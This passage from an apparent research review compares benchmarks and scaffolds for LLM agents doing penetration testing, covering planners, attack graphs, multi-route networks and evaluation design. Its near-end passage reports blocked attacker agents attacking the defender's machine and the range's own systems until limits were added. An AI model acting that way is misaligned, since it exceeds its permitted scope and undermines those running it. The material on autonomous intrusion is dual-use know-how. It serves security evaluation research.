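The researchers tested CheckMate on 120 vulnerable applications against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, the strongest existing system in their tests. CheckMate gained control of a user account on 88 per cent of the applications. The researchers report an improvement in success rates of over 20 per cent. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CheckMate cost 53 per cent less and took 54 per cent less time. It was also more consistent when the researchers ran each task three times, succeeding every time on all of the tasks, while Claude Code did so on 75 per cent.

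On one target, CheckMate took 3 steps and Claude Code took 26. Claude Code kept switching between methods, which is a planning problem, but some of its extra steps followed from an execution mistake. A scan failed for lack of permissions, and Claude Code wrote its own scanner instead of fixing the command.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers gave Claude Code either a searchable library of over 14,000 tool modules or a structured file for its plan. Every version succeeded at least once on the 20 tasks, and CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest, so neither extra knowledge nor a written plan explains the savings by itself. However, the test can't separate the effect of CheckMate's planner from that of its ready-made actions, which save the model from having to work out commands, because no version of Claude Code had the actions without the planner. The targets were also single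 applications, which gave the planner little chance to choose between routes through a network.

### Deciding when to give up on a branch

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines 200 failed runs by five older systems. In 42 per cent, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or misused a tool. In the other 58 per cent, it had what it needed but searched badly or lost track of what it had found. The split between these causes depended on the length of the attack. Better tools fixed 68 per cent of failures on short web challenges, but left 79 per cent unsolved on GOAD, a practice Windows network with five target machines.

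Their own system, PentestGPT v2, estimates how difficult each branch of its tree is:

difficulty = 0.3 × *H* + 0.3 × (1 − *E*) + 0.2 × *C* + 0.2 × (1 − *S*)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1:

- *H* is the estimated number of steps left, compared with the other open branches.
- *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for something proven, such as a working password.
- *C* is the share of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) that is already full.
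- *S* is the success rate on that branch so far.

The agent gathers more information if the difficulty is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. If the difficulty is above 0.8 after at least three attempts, the agent drops the branch, though it may return if it finds new credentials.

Suppose a branch looks longer than any other (*H* = 1), rests on speculation (*E* = 0.3) and has mostly failed (*S* = 0.1). If the context window is 60 per cent full, the difficulty is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.81, so the agent drops the branch. If the window is only 20 per cent full, the difficulty is 0.73 and the agent keeps the branch, even though the network is the same.

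Deng and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Version | Web challenges solved | Practice machines fully controlled | GOAD machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With better tools and attack knowledge | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty-based planning as well | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| With better memory as well | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

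Better tools made the biggest difference on the web challenges but none on GOAD, where only planning and memory helped the agent progress. This supports the idea that path-finding matters more in longer attacks, although planning and memory each gained the agent just one machine. The planner also keeps its tree outside the model, so adding it improved memory too. Deng and colleagues didn't test the memory system without the planner.

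They also measured how the agent searched, which few other studies do. These are averages over the 13 practice machines:

| | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps before changing path | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Share of steps that went back | 8% | 34% |
| Successful changes of path | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The new system, v2, clearly changes path more often, and more often with success, but not through planning alone. On one machine, PentestGPT failed 47 times to crack a password, while v2 switched to another way of logging in, which was explained in a document from its library.

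### Storing findings in a graph

dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, argues that agents fail to link attack steps together because they keep their findings in a long transcript, where connections are easy to miss. His system, ChainGraph, has the agent store each finding in a graph database, along with what it requires and what it makes possible. The agent can then ask the database for a path to the goal.

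In a demonstration based on GOAD, the database returned a seven-step path from a flaw of medium severity to control of the whole network. Its answer was about 98 per cent shorter than the full set of findings. But dos Santos wrote the graph by hand and no agent took part, so the demonstration shows only that a database can find a path through known links. It didn't test whether an agent would discover those links or record them correctly.

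As with BloodHound, a shortest-path search of the database can treat one of two required preconditions as enough. ChainGraph also leaves unconfirmed findings out of its paths, which prevents false chains but may exclude leads that an agent needs to find a new route. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use a graph more actively, by calculating attack paths and adding a summary to the agent's instructions after every five interactions. Because their repairs to the graph delete loops and dead ends, the summary may omit a return route that the agent needs.

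An experiment with two versions of PentestGPT casts some doubt on the idea that memory is the main problem. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, gave both versions a record of what they had already explored, and neither did better. The newer version, with Claude Opus 4.8, had no room to improve because it solved all three targets without the record. The older one, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, sometimes stalled. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues could review, the agent still had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific attack to try, which a graph of past findings wouldn't do for it.

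Peng and colleagues, by contrast, blame poor memory for many of the failures they saw. Both could be right about the systems they studied. Some of Peng and colleagues' systems kept only the last few messages, so better memory would help those.

### Do stronger models need the help?

The cleanest comparison suggests that a plan makes a strong model more reliable but doesn't let it solve new problems. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, ran GPT-5 three times on each of 30 web challenges, with three scaffolds:

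| Scaffold | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19 | 12 | $0.90 |
| With a second model that checks each action | 19 | 14 | $0.64 |
| With a checker and a planner | 19 | 16 | $0.59 |

A difference of two or four challenges could be partly luck, but cost fell in the same order. The agent often pursued plausible but irrelevant ideas when it had no planner, and tended to stop sooner when it had one and the plan wasn't working. Changing the model mattered far more. The older GPT-4.1, run as a single agent, solved only 9 challenges. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19, without any of these additions.

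Some evidence suggests that scaffolds help less as models improve. The fixed tree helped GPT-4 much less than it helped weaker models. Deng and colleagues also found that their five older systems scored closer together on web challenges with a newer model, between 27 and 39 per cent using GPT-4o and between 40 and 49 per cent using GPT-5. They conclude that many of these designs made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. However, the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed only from 12 to 9 percentage points.

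PentestGPT v2 kept a large lead with newer models. With GPT-5.2, it solved 85 per cent of the web challenges, compared with 61 per cent for the best older system. Part of that lead comes from its new tools and knowledge, since the version with only those additions solved 68 per cent. None of these comparisons includes the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, so it's unclear how much a planner would help today's strongest agents.

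An imposed structure can also do harm. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to take over used a communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service and started testing it, but the difficulty rule closed the branch after three failures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't distinguish a difficult but workable route from one that needs a new idea. Nakano and colleagues' tree has a similar drawback, because it limits the agent to techniques the designers included. Nakano and colleagues expect freer agents to do better eventually, as models get better at planning. On a longer target, the newer PentestGPT kept creating tasks to gather information and never chose an attack, which its maintainers blamed on splitting the work into too many small tasks.

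### Testing with and without the aid

A score in these experiments belongs to a model and a scaffold together. The CheckMate researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5 with another model in Claude Code, then kept Sonnet 4.5 and replaced Claude Code. Neither combination managed to confirm an exploitable weakness on any target. Peng and colleagues also tried their two chosen systems with different models, and the better system depended on the model:

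| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

Evaluators who want to measure path-finding should therefore run the same model with and without the planning aid, and keep the tools, attack knowledge and limits the same. They can also add the help in stages. Suppose an agent in the fictional network holds the staff computer *s* and the credential *c*, and its attack on *f* from *s* has just failed. The evaluators count how often it goes on to try the web server *w* in each of these versions:

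1. The agent gets no help.
2. It gets a record of what it holds and has tried.
3. It also gets a list of the actions now possible.
4. A planner tells it which action to take.

If the record alone makes the agent much more likely to try *w*, the agent had probably lost track of its position. If the list makes the difference, it hadn't thought of the step. If only the planner makes the difference, it could see the option but chose badly. If it tries *w* every time and still fails to reach the database, the remaining problem is execution or bad luck.

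An agent's scores with and without a planner both matter for estimating risk, because a real attacker can add a planner too. Evaluators should also include a network with a working route that the planner doesn't know about. If an agent finds this route alone but misses it with the planner, that would show that using a planner can make an agent overlook working routes.

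## Do tests with many routes measure what single-route tests miss?

Tests with many routes or targets give agents choices that single-route tests don't. But the published ones also differ from single-route tests in length, size and difficulty, so a low score doesn't show that an agent chooses badly.

Being able to adapt covers at least four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example in the fictional network |
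|---|---|
| Choosing among targets | Breaking into the staff computer *s* first, because the credential *c* is easier to find there |
| Abandoning a failing route | Trying the web server *w* after the attack on the file server *f* from *s* fails |
| Reusing information found elsewhere | Taking *f* from *w*, then logging in with a credential found on *s* |
| Changing course when the network changes | Going through *w* after a defender disconnects *s* |

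An agent could be good at one of these and bad at another, and most tests create only one or two of the choices.

### Forty targets at once

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 web-based hacking challenges from six collections into one environment. Each challenge normally runs alone, so an agent knows that the one service it sees has a flaw. In CTFExplorer, the agent has to find the services and work out which flaws they have.

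A scan first lists the services, and teams of short-lived agents then work on several at a time. Each agent passes its findings and failed attempts to the next. After three failures on a target, another model can step in and suggest a change of direction. These are the results for the 40 targets:

| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 |
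| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 |

In a further experiment with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved targets took an average of 1.2 to 1.9 agents, while dead ends took 3.8 to 9.3. Larger budgets and more agents didn't reliably help. Rani and colleagues conclude that later agents often repeat earlier exploration without correcting its mistakes.

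The rules partly explain the difference, though. A target becomes a dead end only when the agents give up or run out of resources, and the highest average, 9.3, came from a setting that allowed 10 agents. This experiment also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 55 to 62.5 per cent of targets, but in the main results it found only 7 of 40 correct flags. Either "solved" has a looser meaning here or the runs went very differently.

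The scaffold also makes many of the choices. It puts every service it finds in a queue, so the model doesn't decide which targets to skip. A fixed rule closes a target if several attempts produce no finding of at least medium severity. The model's findings affect when a target closes, and the model can ask for a larger budget, but the results don't show when it would have stopped on its own.

CTFExplorer therefore tests how an agent divides its effort among separate puzzles more than how it chooses a route to one goal. Two additional challenges require the agent to move between machines, from a public service to a hidden internal one. Together they contain five flags, and every model found one or two.

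### Scenarios built from attack trees

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closer to offering a choice of routes. Its designers study a real incident, identify the attacker's decisions and constraints, and turn them into an attack tree. Each node in the tree lists the skill it needs and the conditions it depends on. The designers then build a new environment from the tree.

The benchmark has three levels:

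- A task tests one skill.
- A path follows one branch of the tree through several steps.
- A campaign simulates a full attack with several possible routes.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. This also prevents outsiders from checking how many real choices each tree contains.

Irregular compared two OpenAI models on CyScenarioBench and on separate skills. These are average success rates:

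| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The gap is much larger on the scenarios than on any of the skills, but slightly more reliable execution could explain the whole gap, because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If a scenario had ten steps with equal and independent chances of success, a model would need to succeed at each step 88 per cent of the time to finish 27 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time to finish 59 per cent of the time. The larger gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6 Astra is much better at finding a route. Two of the skill tests were also too easy to show how far it had improved, since it couldn't score above 100 per cent.

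GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, so most of its failures came in scenarios it could complete. To explain those failures, an evaluator would need to know what went wrong in each run. Irregular records wrong branch choices, plans that lead to dead ends and poor troubleshooting, but its published comparison of the two models gives only success rates. It also acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

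### Networks that change during the attack

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI defenders change the network while Claude Opus 4.6 attacked it. In the six-machine MHBench network, the attacker switched to an identical web server when a defender secured the first. It did the same in a 30-machine network, where a defender was on one of ten web servers. The attacker still captured 18 flags instead of 20 because the other nine servers had the same flaw.

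In a larger simulation of a company network, the attacker changed course more impressively. The defender changed the password of every account in the company's directory, but left the default password on the system that monitored the network. The attacker got into the monitoring system, found the new passwords in its logs, and used one to take control of the directory. This route did not exist until the defender changed the passwords, so a test on a fixed network could not have included it.

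The measured effect of the defender is less certain:

| Company network | Time | Machines captured |
|---|---|---|
| No defender, earlier session | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| No defender, best session | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 defending | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Smaller model defending | 4 h 45 min | 11 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare the defended runs with the best undefended session. But the earlier undefended session also captured only 6 machines, partly because some workstations crashed. With so few runs, the defender's effect is hard to separate from ordinary variation.

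In a military scenario, the attacking agent captured 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. After the defender blocked its address, the agent spent about six hours trying and failing to get around the block. But the defended run lasted less than seven hours, and the agent had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture the 16 machines. In another run, the defender's measures mostly missed the attack, but strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the agent out. An agent that captures nothing may therefore have adapted badly, run out of time or had no usable route.

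Some blocked attackers took a route that the test didn't allow, attacking the defender's machine and the system running the range until the team added explicit limits to the attackers' instructions.

### The case for testing stages separately

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, take the opposite approach. They divide an attack on a web application into stages and test each one separately. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios. A fixed procedure collects information about the target, and models do the rest:

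| Stage | Average of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 | Claude 3.7, 0.41 |
| Removing those that don't apply | 0.55 | Claude 3.7, 0.78 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.25 | Qwen-Max, 0.34 |
| Writing a working exploit | 0.26 | Qwen-Max, 0.44 |
| Repairing a faulty exploit | 0.62 | GPT-OSS-120b, 0.81 |

Each stage has its own scoring method, so the scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. The models are also well behind current ones.

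Every task starts from the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake doesn't affect later scores. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o carry out the stages as one complete attack, and replaced its early answers with the experts' one stage at a time. The success rate over 36 runs rose from 31 per cent to 50 per cent with the experts' list of weaknesses, to 53 per cent when their filtering was added, and to 67 per cent when their choices were added too. The remaining failures came from writing and repairing exploits. A single success rate for the whole attack would not have shown which stages caused the failures.

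*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) makes a similar case from tests of five open-source agents on 50 vulnerabilities. Agents exploited up to 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities when they had accurate information about them, but found only about 50 per cent on their own.

Separate tests are also cheaper and easier to repeat. Peng and colleagues note that networks of several machines are relatively expensive to build and maintain. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, the full-network benchmarks have too few tasks for reliable comparisons between systems.

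PentestEval also shows that a stage test can include some choice of route. In the third stage, the model gives each weakness a priority from 0 to 4, taking into account the result of the previous attack. Models often overlooked that one weakness had to be exploited before another, for example to gain a login before attacking a page that requires it. When the team told them the correct immediate aim, their average score rose from 0.25 to 0.50.

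The scoring can still penalize a reasonable choice. It multiplies the correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' ranking by the overlap between their top choices. Suppose an agent in the fictional network holds *s*. The experts give a 4 to both attacking *f* from *s* and searching *s* for *c*, a 2 to breaking into *w*, and a 0 to logging in. A model that gives the search a 3 but otherwise matches the experts has a correlation of 0.95 but an overlap of only 0.5. Its score is 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47, although the attacker can attack *f* and search *s* in either order.

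Full runs have a similar limitation because they count as successful only if the agent reaches the end of the experts' attack chain. Yang and colleagues saw no valid strategies beyond those the experts had listed, but stronger models might find some. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), which also scores agents against reference milestones, acknowledges that its milestones may not cover every valid route.

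### The case against a single goal

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) object in *From Controlled to the Wild* that tests with one predefined goal don't reward exploration and strategy. They criticize PentestEval for measuring how well an agent reproduces a set workflow, and PACEbench, a test with several machines, for counting only flags. One of their own targets came from a collection in which an agent succeeds by finding a single flag. Their experts identified 20 vulnerabilities in that target, and a score based on the flag would leave out most of them.

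One proposed method counts every valid vulnerability an agent reports and adds new ones to the list of known vulnerabilities when experts confirm them. In a trial on three targets with 108 known vulnerabilities, no system found them all in one run. Combining three runs nearly doubled the share one system found, so its runs must have explored different parts of the targets.

This is good evidence that a test with a single flag misses much of what an agent can find, but 20 vulnerabilities are not necessarily 20 routes, since some may lead nowhere and others may be steps on the same route. An attacker needs only one route that works, so a system that finds one quickly and stops could be more dangerous than one that lists all 20 vulnerabilities. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues also argue, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, that tests on a single machine can't adequately capture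 movement through a network. Their objection applies here too, because the three targets are individual applications.

### Do the tests rank models differently?

There is little evidence that models rank very differently on many-route tests than on single-route tests. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of test from Irregular, though by different margins.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, tested seven models on single flaws, on groups of machines and on chains of attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on single flaws and shared first place on groups. Two other models changed places:

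| Model | Single flaws | Groups of machines | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0.000 |
| o4-mini | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.067 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and there were only seven groups and five chains.

Harder tests can also separate models that look equal when tested on one machine. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can set up lasting access to machines. In 65 tasks with several machines, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each carried out the installation on at least one machine 67.7 per cent of the time, but GLM-5.2 completed 27.7 per cent of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 16.9 per cent. To complete a task, an agent had to succeed on every target machine, which an attack tree would show as an AND rather than a choice of routes. The difference between the models may therefore have nothing to do with finding a path.

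Stage tests don't necessarily produce a single model ranking for comparison. In PentestEval, Claude 3.7 was best at gathering weaknesses but tied for last at writing working exploits.

### More chances and more distractions

No published study appears to keep the required skills fixed and vary only the number of working routes. This makes results from tests with many routes hard to interpret, because an extra route can make a network easier or harder for an agent.

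Suppose the staff computer is at first the only way into the fictional network, and every agent has a 0.20 chance of reaching the database. The evaluators then add the web server as a second route. The chance rises to 0.299 for an agent that tries everything, but falls to 0.13 for one that picks a machine at random and stays with it. If a test had equal numbers of both agents, their average would be about 0.21, and the extra route would seem to make almost no difference.

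Liu and colleagues describe a flaw that several models could exploit when the vulnerable machine was alone, but none could exploit when it was in a group. They attribute this to harmless machines distracting the models. However, they also classify the group as one in which every machine has a flaw, so the models may have spent their attempts on other real weaknesses.

*Perry* (2025) tested decoys against an attacker running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of the 10 runs with each of three decoy strategies. Two successes are too few to show how much the decoys reduced the attacker's chances, but they did waste its effort, since about 90 per cent of its commands went to decoys.

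An agent may stay on a dead end even after recognizing it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized.

### A matched experiment

Evaluators could separate these effects by building several versions of one network that differ only in their routes. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses a similar idea to study defences. It distinguishes the effect of removing a real weakness from that of adding decoys, so that the effect of the repair isn't attributed to the decoys.

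Four versions of the fictional network would be enough to start with. The table gives the chance of success for three kinds of agent, using the original probabilities and no limit on time:

| Version | Tries everything | Uses only *s* | Picks one machine and stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route: only *s* exists | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One route and a dead end: *w* leads nowhere | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
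| Many routes: *s* and *w* both work | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Blocked route: the attack on *f* from *s* always fails | 0.16 | 0 | 0.03 |

Comparing the first two versions measures distraction. Comparing the dead-end version with the many-route version measures the benefit of another working route, because the agent sees the same machines in both. In the blocked version, an agent can succeed only if it attacks *f* from *w*.

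With these probabilities, evaluators would need about 300 runs of each version to have a good chance of distinguishing 0.20 from 0.30. They could reduce this number by using steps that the agent almost always completes when tested separately, because most failures in the blocked version would then come from not switching. About 25 runs per agent would usually be enough to distinguish an agent that switches 80 per cent of the time from one that switches 40 per cent.

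The evaluators should also run a version in which *w* is the only way in from the start. If an agent usually succeeds in that version but fails in the blocked one, it can carry out the route through *w* but has trouble switching to it. The evaluators should vary which route they block and give the agent enough time to try both. To test how an agent responds to a change in the network, they could let it use a connection once and then close that connection. To test whether it reuses information, they could put the credential only on *w* and allow attacks on *f* only from *s*.

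Conde and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance. With few runs, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

Running several models on every version would show whether many-route tests measure anything that single-route tests miss. If two models did equally well on the one-route versions but one did much better when its route was blocked, the single-route test would have missed a difference between them. If the blocked version ranked the models in the same order, with similar gaps between their scores, the single-route test would be enough for comparing those models and would take less effort.
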